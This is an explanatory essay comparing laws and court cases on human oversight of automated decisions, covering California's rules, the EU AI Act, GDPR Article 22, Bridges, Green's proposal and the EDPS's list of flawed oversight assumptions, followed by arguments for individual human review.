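California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if that person can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must give notice and usually let people opt out, although they can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. They also don't have to offer an opt-out for some hiring tools, provided that the tool works for its purpose and does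 not unlawfully discriminate. A business would find it hard to show this without counting outcomes by group.

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers build systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. For these uses, the EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

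Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better Together?* (a legal article, not the child-protection experiment with the same main title), argue that anomalies could include unfair outputs. They criticise the Act for not covering oversight by the organisation as a whole or how long oversight should last. Their first criticism matters most for group-level effects, which someone overseeing outputs one at a time can't see.

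The EU has gone further for people who work through apps such as Uber's. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how automated systems affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

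| Rules | Date | Review of single cases | Monitoring of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Yes, before the decision or as a safeguard after it | Not in the article, though the preamble calls for measures against discriminatory effects |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Since February 2026 | Yes, often after the decision and on request | No |
| California's rules | From January 2027 | Yes, usually through an opt-out or an appeal | Partly, through risk assessments and the condition on hiring tools |
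| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Yes, overseers must be able to reverse an output | Not expressly, though other articles require checks for bias in data and monitoring after sale |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | National laws due by December 2026 | Yes, a human must decide on suspensions | Yes, at least every two years |

New York's audit law does the opposite of most of these, since it requires figures for groups but no review of individual decisions.

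In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposed text clarifies that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would bring the EU closer to the British approach.

### What an official must know about a tool

English public law offers a different way to judge human involvement. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a dispute about reorganising schools, Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Applied to predictive models, the argument is that officials can't lawfully rely on a score unless they have found out what it predicts and how often it is wrong.

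On this argument, a caseworker at the invented office would need to know that the score predicts refusals by past caseworkers rather than dishonesty. A caseworker who treats a score of 85 as an 85% chance of fraud has asked the wrong question, even if the model works as its developers intended. The duty probably wouldn't require the caseworker to understand the model's code. Courts give public bodies considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate, so the argument is strongest where officials know almost nothing about a tool.

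Officials often need information about groups, which a caseworker can't produce alone. The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about facial-recognition cameras that scanned crowds for people on a watchlist. The equality duty requires British public bodies, among other things, to consider the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of the software's training data confidential.

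The police pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not fulfil the equality duty. By comparing two faces, an officer can reject a false match but can't tell whether the software produces more false matches for Black women than for White men. Under *Bridges*, the duty to investigate group-level effects therefore falls on the institution, which can't meet it just by adding a reviewer.

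The ruling doesn't require equal outcomes. DWP, for example, can point out that it measured referral rates by nationality and age, which the police had not done for their software. Having measured them doesn't show whether DWP drew reasonable conclusions from the results.

### Making institutions justify a tool first

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes requiring institutions to justify a tool before anyone uses it. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, and manuals for criminal-justice risk scores and the Allegheny tool. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. The others emphasise officials' discretion or require meaningful human input. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

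Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty tools seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge of each decision. Vendors and managers can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this case, and the agency could use the tool only after democratic approval. Green would not allow a tool that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the task, even with human oversight.

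Such a requirement could have exposed problems with the Dutch student-grant formula. Its designers had so little evidence for their criteria that they would have struggled to write a justification. The steering group knew early on whom the criteria mainly selected, and this might have come out before the checks began.

But evidence gathered before launch can't show how people will use a tool later. Kentucky's judges followed the new bail default for a while and then gradually returned to their old habits. An agency approved on the first months' results would have been relying on outdated evidence within a few years, so Green's proposal needs continued monitoring to work well. Staff in Allegheny coped well with many wrong scores, which is evidence against treating human oversight as generally ineffective but is compatible with Green's narrower demand that each agency show evidence for its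 own arrangement.

The European Data Protection Supervisor reached a similar diagnosis in 2025 without offering a legal interpretation. EDPS lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight:

| Subject | Flawed assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People working with the technology | Automation does not influence their judgement; supervision by a person means that the decision is not automated; operators have authority to decide; people and machines together do better; operators have suitable means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings |
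| People's behaviour | Operators know what to do; they are able to do it; they have the right intentions |

These assumptions can fail independently. Polish job advisers had formal authority to change a jobseeker's category, but some managers discouraged them from using it. Participants in the parole experiment saw charts explaining a model's supposed bias, but still misread the direction of the bias 40% of the time. An organisation that fixes one weakness, for example by adding an override button, may still have the others.

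The EDPS recommends strengthening human review by giving operators enough time, training and real authority. It also recommends audits, sampling and feedback from the people affected. Under its definition, oversight is effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, which is a harder standard to meet than having a person sign the decision.

### Why people may still be owed individual review

Some of the arguments for keeping staff in a decision process do not depend on accuracy. They would still apply if an agency proved that its model made fewer mistakes than its staff and that the staff's overrides made the results slightly worse, even though the agency could then save money and reduce errors by removing the staff.

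One concern is dignity, because a score evaluates a person by how other people with similar records behaved. Hildebrandt notes in her Jotwell review that Article 22 is partly a response to organisations applying patterns from other people's data to anyone who fits them. An applicant accused of lying about their rent might reasonably want someone to consider what they did, rather than what similar tenants did. Lipsky observed that human officials also judge by type, so replacing software with a person does not guarantee such attention. The person has to be willing to engage with the applicant's own account.

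The right to be heard makes that engagement more concrete. The three Uber drivers who won on this point in 2023 could not answer the accusations against them before they lost their accounts. A driver flagged for a detour might have been avoiding a closed road. Even a driver with no good answer would have learned the accusation and had a chance to dispute it, which many people would consider part of fair treatment.

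Some relevant facts are also missing from the data. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student has been caring for siblings, and can then extend deadlines or offer a different form of assessment. They see empathy as necessary for this kind of fairness. A larger dataset could not fully replace it, because nobody knows in advance which circumstance will matter, and the student may mention it only to someone they trust.

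Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi also argue that human oversight keeps someone accountable, since an AI system can't be legally liable. This is the weakest of these arguments when the reviewer has little power. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a caseworker has ten minutes to review a case and no information about the model's errors, holding the caseworker responsible protects the managers who designed the process.

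People disagree about how far a right to human judgement should extend. Green accepts, citing Aziz Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but also holds, citing Reuben Binns, that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. On that view, few people would need an official to calculate a standard student grant, but an official would have to decide whether someone was at fault for resigning.

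A right that people must claim will also fail to protect many of the people it is meant for. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, PPC Land reports. Reviewing every adverse decision before it takes effect avoids this problem and need not take much time. The invented office refuses 30 applicants a month, so an hour's conversation with each would take 30 hours, less than one caseworker's working week. If the office held these conversations before the refusals took effect, an explanation about a dying parent could still change the outcome.
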